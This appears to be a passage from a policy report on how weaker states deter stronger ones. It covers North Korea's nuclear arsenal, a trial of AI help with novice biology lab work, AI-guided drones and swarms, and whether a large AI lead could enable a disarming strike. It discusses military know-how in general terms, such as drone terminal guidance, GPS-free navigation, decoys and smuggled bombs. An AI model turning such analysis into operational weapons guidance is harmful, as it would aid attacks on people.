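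North Korea also shows its opponents its weapons by parading its missiles and filming their launches. In 2022 it passed a law under which its forces would launch a nuclear strike automatically if an attack endangered their command system. Saddam gave his missile commanders a similar instruction in 1991 but kept it secret. Because North Korea's law is public, it might affect what American planners do, though they may doubt that anyone would obey it.

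North Korea's threat to use nuclear weapons is more believable when the regime is already close to falling. The United States has said that any North Korean nuclear attack would end the regime, so Kim Jong Un would be foolish to start a nuclear war over a border incident. But he would have much less to lose if American troops were closing in on his bunker.

It is harder to show that nuclear weapons are the reason the United States has not attacked North Korea. In 1994, when North Korea had no tested bomb, President Bill Clinton's government considered bombing its main nuclear site. American commanders estimated that a war would cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first 90 days, and the United States and North Korea reached a deal instead. Thousands of North Korean guns were, and still are, within range of greater Seoul, where about half of South Koreans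 live. China has also had a defence treaty with North Korea since 1961, and Russia signed a new one in 2024. Nuclear weapons probably made an already strong deterrent much stronger.

Few weak states could build nuclear weapons as North Korea did. A state is in most danger just before it gets a bomb, when a stronger opponent has a reason to attack and doesn't yet have to fear nuclear retaliation. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007. The United States and Israel bombed Iran, which had highly enriched uranium but no bomb, in 2025 and again in 2026. North Korea got through this period with its artillery aimed at Seoul, and it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, while the United States was preparing to invade Iraq.

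Nuclear weapons have also done little for North Korea beyond deterrence. In Hanoi in 2019, Kim offered President Trump the closure of his main nuclear site if the United States lifted most sanctions. Trump refused, and the sanctions remained. The weapons may also have made North Korea bolder, which would fit Paul's account of weaker states. In 2010 an international investigation blamed North Korea for sinking a South Korean warship and killing 46 sailors. Later that year it shelled a South Korean island.

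### What AI could do for novices and for states

In 2025, several AI companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). Those tests mostly measured knowledge, and a person who knows the answers may still fail in a laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks the participants worked on five laboratory tasks that modelled steps in building a virus from its genetic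 sequence. They had no teacher and no instructions beyond the goal of each task.

Only 4 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without. Participants in both groups said YouTube was the most helpful resource, perhaps because many laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

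So few people succeeded that the trial could have missed a real benefit. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. People with AI got further through almost every stage of the work. Combining all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a huge effect from mid-2025 models, but weak evidence about a modest one. It also left out much of what a real project involves, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

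Nobody appears to have published a similar trial with later, more capable models, and the public evidence about them comes mainly from their developers. Anthropic distinguishes between help with known chemical and biological weapons and help with novel ones, which could be worse than anything in the past. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not reached its threshold for novel weapons. OpenAI similarly distinguishes between helping novices with known threats and helping experts create new ones. Outsiders can check only part of the evidence behind these companies' judgements of their own products.

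For states, Anthropic's remark about well-resourced attackers matters more than the trial. A government that wants biological weapons can hire biologists, so it gains little from a model that helps novices work without experts. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained scientists may get more from AI than novices do, because they can ask better questions and spot wrong answers. If so, a small programme of the kind Cross and Carus describe, with a few dozen scientists and no effective weapon, might get further with AI than without it.

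But biological weapons deter badly mainly because they are illegal, which makes them hard for a government to announce, and because an opponent can prepare once they are announced. More scientific help would not solve either problem, and a lack of skill was never the main obstacle. In 1993 an American government study estimated that more than 100 countries could develop biological weapons, over four times as many as ever tried. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people over six decades, yet historians know so little about how it meant to use the weapons that they doubt it had a military doctrine for them.

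AI might reduce some of the uncertainty about the effects of biological weapons. Biberman (2021), in *The Technologies and International Politics of Genetic Warfare*, thinks that AI and new biology are solving the practical problems that made these weapons unattractive, including their lack of precision. If she is right, they would become less dangerous to the user's own population. But she also finds that a state has to choose between revealing such a weapon to deter an opponent and concealing it to surprise one. A more precise weapon might tempt an aggressor without being a better deterrent.

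### Detection, attribution and vaccines

Biological attack has long been cheaper than defence. Koblentz reports that a new vaccine cost $300–400 million and took eight to ten years to develop. He thought it unclear whether advances in biology would help the attacker or the defender more. A rich country can now develop and deliver a vaccine much faster. Americans began receiving COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

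AI may shorten vaccine development further, but probably by less than people expect. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, without today's AI models. Trials and manufacturing took nearly all of the remaining time. AI could help more with detection, by finding unusual patterns in hospital records or sewage samples before doctors recognise an outbreak. People would still have to accept the treatment. Before the Iraq war, the US government wanted to vaccinate 440,000 civilian health workers against smallpox but reached fewer than 40,000.

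Attribution means working out who carried out an attack. In a 2020 competition, the best programs ranked over a thousand laboratories as possible sources of a piece of engineered DNA, and the correct one was in the top ten over 90% of the time. Those laboratories had all shared samples publicly. The method would do much worse against the states that matter most here, because a secret military laboratory would not share its samples.

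Better attribution would affect secret attacks, one of the few uses of biological weapons that might appeal to a weak state. It would hardly affect a deterrent threat, since a state that threatens retaliation wants its opponent to know who is responsible. In an NTI special report, Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane argue that stronger attribution, together with more transparency and accountability, would discourage governments from seeking biological weapons at all.

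Rich states would probably get all of these defences first. At the end of 2021, a year after vaccination against COVID-19 began, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, while most people in rich countries had. If a poor state released a contagious disease, its enemy's population could be vaccinated within a year while its own people were still waiting for doses.

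## What AI adds to a weaker state's drones, and who can get it

AI can do more for a cheap drone than for a biological arsenal. Many drones fail because jamming cuts the pilot's radio link or blocks satellite navigation. Software on the drone can then take over. In the deterrence condition, this software raises t, the share of surviving weapons that get through. If better guidance raised t from 20% to 30% in the port example, the leading state's expected loss would rise from $40 billion to $60 billion. But the software doesn't protect a drone from guns or interceptors, and the leading state can use it too.

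### Guidance for the last few hundred metres

The pilot of an FPV drone often loses the video in the last seconds of a flight, because there is a jammer near the target or the drone has dropped behind a ridge that blocks the signal. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen while the link still works. Software then finds the same vehicle in each new frame and steers towards it, even if the pilot can no longer see anything. The Kyiv Independent compares this to the focus tracking in ordinary cameras. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) notes that American weapons have had similar functions for decades, and that the main change is that they have become cheaper and more common.

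The extra hardware is a small computer that processes video from the drone's camera. RBC-Ukraine gives a price of $50–100 for a module made by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, while Steckler gives $300.

In 2025, CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimated that drones succeeded about 10–20% of the time without this kind of autonomy and 70–80% of the time with it. Success could mean landing within a reasonable distance of the target, so the share of precise hits was probably lower. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, claims that his company's product raised one brigade's hit rate from 20% to 80%, but this result is preliminary.

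If a $500 drone hits 15% of the time, each hit costs about $3,300. Adding a $300 module and raising the hit rate to 75% would cut that to about $1,070. Even if the module only doubled the hit rate from 20% to 40%, the cost per hit would fall from $2,500 to $2,000. So the module would be worth buying even if the claims about it were badly exaggerated.

Ukraine has since tested seven companies' systems against a moving target, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. Each drone flew 2 kilometres, locked onto a light armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and tried to hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six companies passed, which required at least two hits in three attempts. *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, an earlier Euromaidan Press article, had said that such drones could not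 yet hit moving trucks, so this looks like progress. But a drone with a 60% chance of hitting would pass the test about 65% of the time, so the results don't confirm a hit rate of 80%. The ministry also doesn't mention any jamming or smoke during the trial.

Ukraine began using terminal guidance widely on FPV drones in 2025 and on longer-range winged drones in 2026, according to the website Trench Art. In *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, Rozouvan (2026) cites a defence source who says Ukraine used that many Hornets in three months and AI guided most of the strikes. That is about 110 Hornets a day, compared with roughly 10,000 FPV drones a day. The ministry says successful AI-guided strikes increased tenfold during 2026, but doesn't give the starting number.

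Russia has similar technology. It claimed by mid-2024 that its Lancet drones hit their targets 77.7% of the time, according to *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026). This self-reported figure doesn't show how much autonomy contributed.

Smoke, fog and dust can hide a target from the camera, and both armies use inflatable or plywood decoys. Steckler reports that the best recognition models perform about 30% worse on a small onboard computer than their laboratory versions do. CSIS is more optimistic, saying the software can see through some decoys and camouflage that fool people, as long as it keeps receiving new pictures from the front. A new disguise might therefore work only until engineers retrain the model.

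Fibre-optic cables also defeat jamming, without any AI. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) estimates that 32% of Ukraine's drones and 24% of Russia's are controlled through one. At short range, terminal guidance therefore adds less than a comparison with radio-controlled drones suggests. It matters more for drones that fly too far to trail a cable.

### Navigation without satellite signals

A drone flying to a distant refinery needs to know where it is, but jamming can block its GPS. It can estimate its position from its speed, direction and time in the air, but the errors add up. To take an illustrative figure, if the estimate drifted by 1% of the distance flown, the drone would be 2 kilometres off course after 200 kilometres. CSIS says that target-recognition software in combat works from about 1 kilometre away on average, so the drone might fly past the refinery without recognising it.

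To correct the drift, software compares the view from the drone's camera with stored satellite images and works out where the drone is. If it did this accurately every 20 kilometres, the same drone would never be more than about 200 metres off course.

The drone needs a camera, stored maps and a processor. According to Steckler, the best systems also combine several kinds of sensor, and each adds weight and uses power. Large winged drones can carry this equipment more easily than small FPV drones. They also fly higher, where the ground looks more like a satellite image but radar can find them more easily. Poor visibility and rapid changes on the ground make it harder to match the camera's view to the maps, and open water has few features to match.

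There is less evidence on how well autonomous navigation works than on terminal guidance. CSIS's success rates don't separate navigation from the final approach. A Russian security source told the news agency Tass that most Ukrainian drones attacking Russia follow pre-programmed routes by themselves, but that doesn't show how they correct their position. RBC-Ukraine cites Ukrainian experts as saying that Russia is fielding the V2U, a drone that navigates partly by itself and can fly about 100 kilometres.

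An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that an error during a 200-kilometre flight could endanger civilians or friendly troops. He expects operators to keep guiding drones to the right area before letting them search. A state retaliating against refineries might accept more errors, and its task would be easier because refineries are large and don't move.

### Coordinating many drones

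Nick Brown, a weapons expert at Janes, says Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornet drones towards an area more than 100 miles away and let AI guide them to any targets they find (quoted in Teslova 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). The drones don't need to communicate with one another, unlike drones in a swarm, which share what they see and divide up the work.

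If eight drones each chose at random among eight identical vehicles, they would attack about five different vehicles on average. Coordination could let them attack all eight, an increase of about half. That is useful but much smaller than the improvement CSIS reports from autonomous guidance. Needing fewer pilots may matter more, because one person could direct eight drones instead of one.

Every drone in a swarm needs a processor and a radio. The radio links restore some of the vulnerability to jamming that terminal guidance removes. A swarm that needs a person's approval to attack must also keep a link to its operator.

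Swarms are still mostly at the demonstration stage. In a British test in Wales, two of eight drones scouted ahead while the others tracked targets that imitated an armoured column, according to a Telegraph report relayed by the Ukrainian site Izvestia. After a human operator gave permission, the swarm carried out a simulated bombing. Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, says the army has completed eight weeks of experiments with an eight-drone swarm and plans more in 2026 and 2027. Ruzic also describes a March 2026 exercise with Chinese swarms of uncrewed boats.

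Steckler calls Ukraine's swarming technology immature and says it still needs at least one pilot. Azhnyuk, The Fourth Law's chief executive, hopes that full autonomy will eventually make Ukraine's FPV forces a hundred times stronger, but in January 2026 he called the state of swarming "overstated". A test with eight drones is also weak evidence of how hundreds would perform. Eight drones form 28 pairs, while 200 form 19,900, so a large swarm can't simply have every drone communicate with every other.

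### Small onboard models and large frontier models

A state can trail far behind in frontier AI and still build good guided drones. The model on a drone has to recognise a few dozen kinds of object and follow one of them, which takes far less computing power than running a leading chatbot. Ukraine retrained publicly available models on its own combat footage, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Ukraine and Russia have used Nvidia's Jetson, a small computer for running AI on devices such as drones. Russia gets Jetsons through grey-market suppliers despite sanctions.

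Frontier models are more useful for work away from the drone, such as searching intelligence reports or planning thousands of strikes, as Claude helped American planners do in Iran. They might also help a drone tell a working tank from a wreck or a soldier from a civilian. But models that reason in language about images are still mostly confined to simulations and demonstrations, and they run too slowly on a drone's processor for combat.

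Even at the frontier, open-weight models trail the best closed models by only months. Epoch AI estimated the gap at about four months in May 2026. The UK AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months in July, but on cyber tasks only. Neither figure measures how well a model recognises a camouflaged launcher or plans an air defence. The gap would also grow if companies stopped releasing strong open-weight models.

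A state that downloads a large model still needs hardware to run it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that the smaller of two models OpenAI released in 2025 fits in 16 gigabytes of memory, and the larger needs a single 80-gigabyte processor. A weak state can afford a few such processors. Searching video on a large scale would take far more, and the state would probably have to put many of them in a few buildings, which a leading state could bomb. The small computers inside drones avoid this weakness because they are as scattered as the drones.

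### Battlefield data, crews and Chinese parts

Ukraine has years of video from a war full of drones, which many richer states lack. Its Avengers database includes sensor data from over 6 million detections of objects such as tanks, soldiers and Shahed drones, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *British companies to access prized Ukraine data to develop AI drone swarms*. Up to 12 British companies will be able to train models on it.

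The United States collects a lot of military data but has struggled to use it. In 2024 the manager of an American army AI project described the army's data as scattered and unlabelled. A weaker state that has been fighting might therefore train better drone software than a richer state at peace. But a weak state at peace has neither the combat footage nor the money. Pictures of Russian tanks in Ukrainian fields would only partly help it train software to recognise American vehicles in a desert or landing ships in a harbour.

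Steckler says every uncrewed system in Ukraine still needs at least one pilot, and many need a crew. A foreign adviser can hand over an AI model on a memory card, but training thousands of pilots, mechanics and commanders takes much longer. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang conclude in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) that conflict zones have so far spread human skill rather than AI knowledge. Mexican cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020 and 260 in the first half of 2023, and cartel members later reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones.

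Manufacturing capacity is another limit. Seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones a year in 2022, while more than 500 made 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. Ukraine achieved this 900-fold increase in three years while fighting for survival and with foreign money. A weak state that waited until an invasion to expand production might lose before its factories were ready.

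Ukraine may already have reduced its dependence on Chinese parts. StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* claims that China stopped sending drone components to Ukraine in 2025, that Ukraine quickly found other suppliers and that at least 70% of its drones are now entirely Ukrainian-built. Steckler thinks the United States would need alternatives to Chinese components to mass-produce autonomous drones, and that these alternatives don't yet exist. A weak state on good terms with China could therefore have an advantage over the United States in producing such drones, for as long as China kept supplying it.

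### Does adoption matter more than invention?

Scharre argued in Foreign Affairs that more determined competitors will overtake the United States as the leading military unless it adapts. On this view, a state doesn't need to invent the best AI if it puts good AI into its forces faster than its rivals. Horowitz, who coined the term precise mass, similarly thinks that adopting a weapon takes organisational change as well as money. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding calls it an "innovation fallacy" to judge states by what they invent instead of by how widely they can spread it.

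Rich militaries can be slow to change. Steckler, a former army aviator, notes that the US Army took twelve years to replace its fitness test. Ruzic says Western weapons programmes typically take five to ten years, while the makers of Russia's Lancet respond to operators' complaints within weeks. He argues that sanctions and other constraints have forced Russia to value speed and low cost over perfection, and that the result is more lethal.

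Ruzic's evidence is too weak for a claim that broad. It relies heavily on Russia's own hit rate and on documented strikes, which probably over-represent successes because armies tend to publish them. He accepts that scarcity can also leave a military without the technology or people it needs. Many poor states have had tight budgets for decades without producing anything like the Lancet.

The United States also adopts some AI quickly. The number of Maven users doubled in less than a year, probably because adding users to existing software is easier than building a drone force. Steckler thinks a total war would remove most of the political and bureaucratic obstacles to adopting drones, though building missing factories and retraining an army would still take time. A weaker state's head start in adoption is therefore probably most useful in a short or limited war, when the leading state isn't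 under enough pressure to change.

David Petraeus, a retired American general, and Isaac Flanagan make a stricter version of the adoption argument. Hvylya's *Petraeus Reveals the Real Autonomous Warfare Problem Hiding Behind the Drone Hype* reports that they think the winners will be the forces that redesign command around autonomous weapons, rather than those with the most drones. A small army might find that easier because it has less to reorganise. But it would also need commanders willing to give up control, and many authoritarian governments avoid delegating control because they fear their own officers.

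### When both sides have the same tools

A weaker state's gain from AI may not last once its opponent has the same tools. Tattar, who teaches at the US Naval War College, argues that militaries copy and counter new technology so quickly that the benefit of having it first soon disappears (The Signal, 2025). Interceptors are already becoming more autonomous. In late 2025 a Ukrainian deputy defence minister said that fully automated interceptor drones did not exist yet (BBC, *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*). The next year, Ukraine announced that one of its interceptors had destroyed a Shahed with 95% of the process automated (Euromaidan Press, *One click from operator*). A leading state could use such interceptors against a weaker state's drones.

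Commey's model helps show how long an advantage might last. It addresses a different question, whether an AI laboratory should publish a model that could help both attackers and defenders. If the laboratory withholds the model, each group may still get an equivalent by theft, by developing its own or from a foreign release. The chance that a group has one after t years is

1 − e^(−λt)

where λ is the rate at which the group acquires equivalents. If the published model would be worth q to the group, publication adds an expected

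q × e^(−λt)

Publication therefore adds most for groups that would otherwise have waited longest, if the model is equally useful to all of them. Commey uses an illustrative λ of 0.70 a year for defenders, which means an average wait of 1.43 years. At that rate, a weaker state would have a 50% chance of having an equivalent model after one year and an 88% chance after three. Publication would therefore add half of q after one year and 12% of q after three. The leading state gains little from the release because it already has a model at least as good.

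The model assumes that a group's chance of acquiring an equivalent stays constant over time and doesn't depend on what other groups do, but one leak could give every group an equivalent at once. It also treats access as all or nothing, though a state may get a substitute that works only for some tasks. The rates are assumed rather than measured, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than the percentages.

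Commey also allows for a delay between downloading a model and using it effectively, so the speed of adoption still matters. If a weaker state took three months to put a new model into its drones and the leading state took twelve, the weaker state would be ahead for nine months, until both had the model. To stay ahead, it would have to keep adopting new models faster than the leading state. In Ukraine, the lead in drones has often passed from one side to the other within months.

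States with the same tools may not benefit equally from them. Terminal guidance helps a weaker state more if its opponent relies mainly on jamming. An article in Georgetown Security Studies Review notes that states have more infrastructure and expensive equipment to protect than the insurgents they fight. A leading state would often have the same problem against a weaker one. But the article adds that autonomous weapons could let rich governments send fewer soldiers into danger. If Mack was right that casualties turn the public against a limited war, drones could help a leading state keep fighting one for longer.

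## Whether a large AI lead could disarm the weaker state

A weaker state can often copy its opponent's tools within months, but some writers expect the leading state to pull so far ahead that copying no longer helps. They think this lead could come from superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, or from less advanced AI that makes weapons research and manufacturing much faster and cheaper. The leading state could then find most of the weaker state's weapons and shoot down the rest.

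Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the boldest case that a large AI lead could disarm a weaker state in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024). His example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years over Iraq. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks that billions of automated scientists and engineers could turn a lead of one to three years into an equally decisive advantage, even against nuclear weapons.

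The Gulf War shows that a large technological lead can destroy an army in open desert. But coalition aircraft spent weeks hunting Iraq's mobile missile launchers, and an official American survey of the air war found no firm proof that they had destroyed any. Aschenbrenner's claim about compressing decades of research into a few years is a forecast. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) called his essay useful but noted that it relied on a lot of speculation and projection.

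### How much AI speeds up weapons research

The best evidence that AI can speed up research comes from outside the military. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) points out that the accuracy of computer predictions for the most complex proteins rose from about 14% to 32% between 1994 and 2016. At that pace, predictions would not have matched laboratory measurements until the 2070s, but the AI program AlphaFold came close within a few years.

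Protein prediction suited AI unusually well because researchers had many known structures to train on and could check the answers. A state that hides missile launchers tries to deny its opponent both known examples and a way to check its answers. As of November 2025, Generous and colleagues, writing for the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, but they warn that another country would keep such a breakthrough secret. *AI and International Security* (2026), an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, says that very few measurements of AI's effect on science exist. Pruet was also one of Generous's co-authors.

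Testing and construction limit how much AI can speed up weapons development. Govind Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, accepts that even an infinitely capable AI would have to wait for people to run experiments. Suppose a new interceptor needs six years of design, then four years of testing and factory construction. If AI made the design work a hundred times faster, the project would still take just over four years.

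### Finding launchers and leaders first

A leading state would try to lower s, the share of the weaker state's weapons that survive its first strike. The United States probably collects more satellite pictures and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and AI could search them for launchers. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* for Foreign Affairs, discussed this on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026. They noted that pictures from military parades could help train the AI. A state that displays its missiles to deter an attack may therefore also help its opponent recognise them.

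The AI wouldn't have to pinpoint each launcher. If it narrowed the search to a few valleys, the attacker could bombard all of them.

The weaker state can respond cheaply by hanging netting over roads, moving launchers at night or under cloud, and building decoys that look and drive like real launchers. If it had 100 launchers and 900 decoys that the attacker couldn't tell apart, the attacker would have to destroy 1,000 targets at almost the same time. None of this requires advanced AI, though the decoys would have to improve as the attacker's software did. Even finding and bombing a site may not disable it permanently. In 2026, Iranian engineers dug out missile tunnels that had been bombed.

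Pimpale thinks a surprise attack in peacetime would avoid most of these difficulties. Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in known garrisons and only a few missile submarines at sea. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while the victim's leaders would need at least fifteen to assess the attack and order a response. A state can reduce this danger by keeping its launchers dispersed all the time, but that is expensive and makes nuclear weapons harder to guard. Drones are much easier to keep dispersed.

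Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find, because seawater blocks radar and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could help find them by combining sonar with magnetic sensors and satellite pictures of their faint wakes. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the attacker would still need to find every submarine at once, since a single one can carry up to 200 warheads.

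The US Navy had temporary success tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and 1980s, partly because the submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. As an illustration rather than a prediction, Pruet and colleagues imagine AI making progress in undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030, which would bring a century of advances by 2040. But most weak states have no missile submarines, so they depend on what they can hide on land.

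Killing a country's leaders is easier than finding all its launchers, but it may not prevent retaliation. Iran kept firing in 2026 after losing its supreme leader on the first day of the war. Governments can also give orders in advance. British missile submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander would open after concluding that a nuclear attack had destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if its leaders were killed.

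Hacking the weaker state's command network might delay its response and give the attacker more time to hunt launchers. But the attacker would know the network only partly, and would have to rehearse on a model of it because a rehearsal on the real network might look like the start of a war.

### Intercepting nearly everything

Weapons that survive the first strike still have to get through the defences. AI could lower the share that get through, t, by predicting flight paths, telling warheads from decoys and helping engineers design cheaper interceptors. Defences are already close to a very low t against slow drones. Ukraine stops about nine in ten propeller-driven Shaheds, though only about two-thirds of the jet-powered ones.

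Intercontinental missiles are far harder to stop. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors for them, each with a 55% chance of hitting. Firing four at each of eleven missiles would use all 44. If each shot succeeded or failed independently, the United States would have a 96% chance of stopping any one missile but only a 63% chance of stopping all eleven.

Pimpale thinks AI could make it affordable to add thousands of ground-based interceptors and about 100,000 in orbit. Orbiting interceptors could hit a missile soon after launch, before it releases its decoys, but most would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any given moment. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18. If the requirement rose in proportion, 100,000 interceptors could stop about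 60 missiles launched together from one area. That might be enough for North Korea's arsenal but not for Russia's.

Winter-Levy said the United States was discussing spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's intercontinental missiles. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, Pimpale (2026) expects that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. At a tenth of the price, the same system would cost around $350 billion, or $17.5 billion a year, which the United States could easily afford. But nobody has yet shown that AI can cut these costs by nearly that much.

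A shield also takes years to build, and the weaker state can see it being built. The Trump administration estimated that Golden Dome, its planned missile defence, would take three years, which *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers generous. In that time the weaker state could build more missiles and decoys, or find a way to avoid the shield. Winter-Levy thinks a state could place small nuclear devices in enemy territory, much as Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia. Interceptors could not stop a bomb that was already beside its target. The weaker state would be trying to prevent a war, but it might start one if customs officers or spies found the bomb.

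### Outproducing the weaker state

Aschenbrenner expects robots to build factories that turn out millions of interceptors and billions of drones. He considers economic growth of tens of percent a year plausible. At 30%, an economy would grow tenfold in about nine years. A leading state with such factories would not have to ration interceptors as American commanders did in 2026, so a weaker state could no longer hope to exhaust the leader's defences.

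Robots would need metal, chips and electricity, though. Situational Awareness itself says that American generating capacity has barely grown in a decade, and that environmental review and permitting can take ten years for power projects. A government that felt threatened might waive the reviews, but it would still have to build the power stations and open the mines. It would have to finish before the weaker state found more protection, perhaps by buying robots and weapons from a rival great power.

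Building a few scarce weapons faster would matter more than increasing production in general. The United States ran short of Patriot missiles despite its wealth because each one takes about two years to build. Automation that cut this to two months would weaken one of the main advantages of cheap drones. It would help less in the Strait of Hormuz, where a few hidden launchers were enough to frighten shipowners.

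### Fighting with machines

A leading state that sent machines instead of soldiers might avoid much of the public opposition that Mack linked to casualties. Some of the national security experts Pruet and colleagues interviewed feared that AI could make war politically easier to wage and make "riskless warfare" seem normal.

Robots might have helped the United States reopen the Strait of Hormuz, if Byman is right that Trump held back because he feared American deaths. Uncrewed boats could sweep mines and ground robots could search the coast for launchers, but merchant crews would still have to decide whether to sail.

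Keeping soldiers out of danger also does not guarantee public support for a war. Few Americans died in the Iran war, but it was still unpopular, partly because it raised oil prices. A robot army would not have protected Qatar's gas plants or lowered petrol prices.

Automation could also change how much a government cares about damage at home. A reader of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argued that destruction might matter less to a country that could restore its AI systems from backups. The essay's author replied that a democracy would still want to be nearly certain of avoiding a catastrophic response, but also worried that leaders might take more risks once they no longer needed their civilians to run the economy. Less concern about damage would lower D in the deterrence condition, because damage affects the decision only as much as the leading state's government cares about it.

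### What a large lead does to the port example

Suppose AI lets the leading state destroy 90% of the neighbour's drones on the ground instead of half, and intercept 95% of the rest instead of 80%. This cuts s from 0.5 to 0.1 and t from 0.2 to 0.05. The expected loss falls from $40 billion to

0.1 × 0.05 × 0.8 × $500 billion = $2 billion.

Only 100 of the neighbour's 20,000 drones would arrive, compared with 2,000 before. To restore the original threat, the neighbour would need 400,000 drones, which at $35,000 each would cost $14 billion instead of $700 million. The same AI would probably also make the port easier to capture, which would bring the leading state's expected gain back towards $70 billion, and the drones would no longer deter it.

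A much larger D can make up for low values of s and t. The figures in this table are all invented:

| Threat | s | t | w | D | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones, without the large AI lead | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | $500 billion | $40 billion |
| Drones, with the large AI lead | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.8 | $500 billion | $2 billion |
| Fifty nuclear warheads, with the same lead | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.8 | $50 trillion | $200 billion |
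| Engineered pandemic | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.04 | $10 trillion | $100 billion |

The nuclear threat would still deter an attack on the port. Each of the neighbour's fifty warheads has only a 0.5% chance of surviving and getting through, but if those chances are independent, there is a 22% chance that at least one does. The neighbour might not retaliate, which lowers the leading state's risk of losing a city to about 18%.

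If better AI cut each warhead's chance of getting through by another two-thirds, the expected loss from attacking would fall to about $67 billion, slightly less than the port is worth. The leading state would then come out ahead on average by attacking. But it would still face about a 6% risk of losing a city, and few presidents would accept that risk for a port.

How much of the arsenal survives matters less with a pandemic, because one release could spread by itself. The table sets w very low because the disease might spread back to the neighbour. If the leading state thought the chance of use was 1% instead of 4%, the expected loss would be only $25 billion. Any estimate of that chance is close to a guess, so an engineered pandemic is an unreliable deterrent even when the calculated loss seems large enough to deter.

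Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* distinguishes a decisive advantage, which makes a state almost certain to win, from an overwhelming advantage, which lets it win while suffering almost no harm. A weaker state that can't prevent a decisive advantage may still be able to prevent an overwhelming one.

### How long could nuclear deterrence last?

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think nuclear deterrence will probably survive, because each improvement in finding weapons gives the other side a reason to hide them better. They expect this competition to be costly and possibly unstable. They also doubt that a president would trust an AI system's assessment of where all of China's nuclear weapons were. But they acknowledge that very rapid progress could leave an opponent no time to respond.

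Pimpale is more worried about that possibility. He estimates that a country with a sufficient AI lead could prepare a disarming strike in two to five years, because it could answer its opponent's countermeasures faster than the opponent could produce new ones. His conclusion depends on AI making large satellite networks and missile defences cheap. He considers only whether the strike is technically feasible, not whether a government would order it.

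I find it useful to separate their claims by time.

A weaker state can put up netting and build decoys within months, while a network of 100,000 interceptors would take years to build. The weaker state should therefore be able to keep up at first, but it would have more trouble later if the leading state's factories and software kept improving and its own did not.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* similarly argues that nuclear weapons mainly give a state time, which helps only if the state can use it to develop its own AI. China probably could. Russia has many warheads but little AI industry, and might slowly lose its economic influence until it was vulnerable to political collapse, as the Soviet Union was. Small nuclear powers would be even easier to overcome, because they have fewer warheads and depend more on outsiders. China, for instance, has leverage over North Korea through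 coal and food.

These are all forecasts, and the historical evidence supports only parts of them. Nuclear states have competed to hide their own weapons and find each other's since the early Cold War, and none has carried out a disarming strike on another. But no state has had the kind of AI lead that Pimpale describes. Generous and colleagues suggest preparing many different ways to retaliate, so that one discovery can't defeat them all. A poor state could afford only a few, and Generous and colleagues admit that preparing many could cause an arms race.

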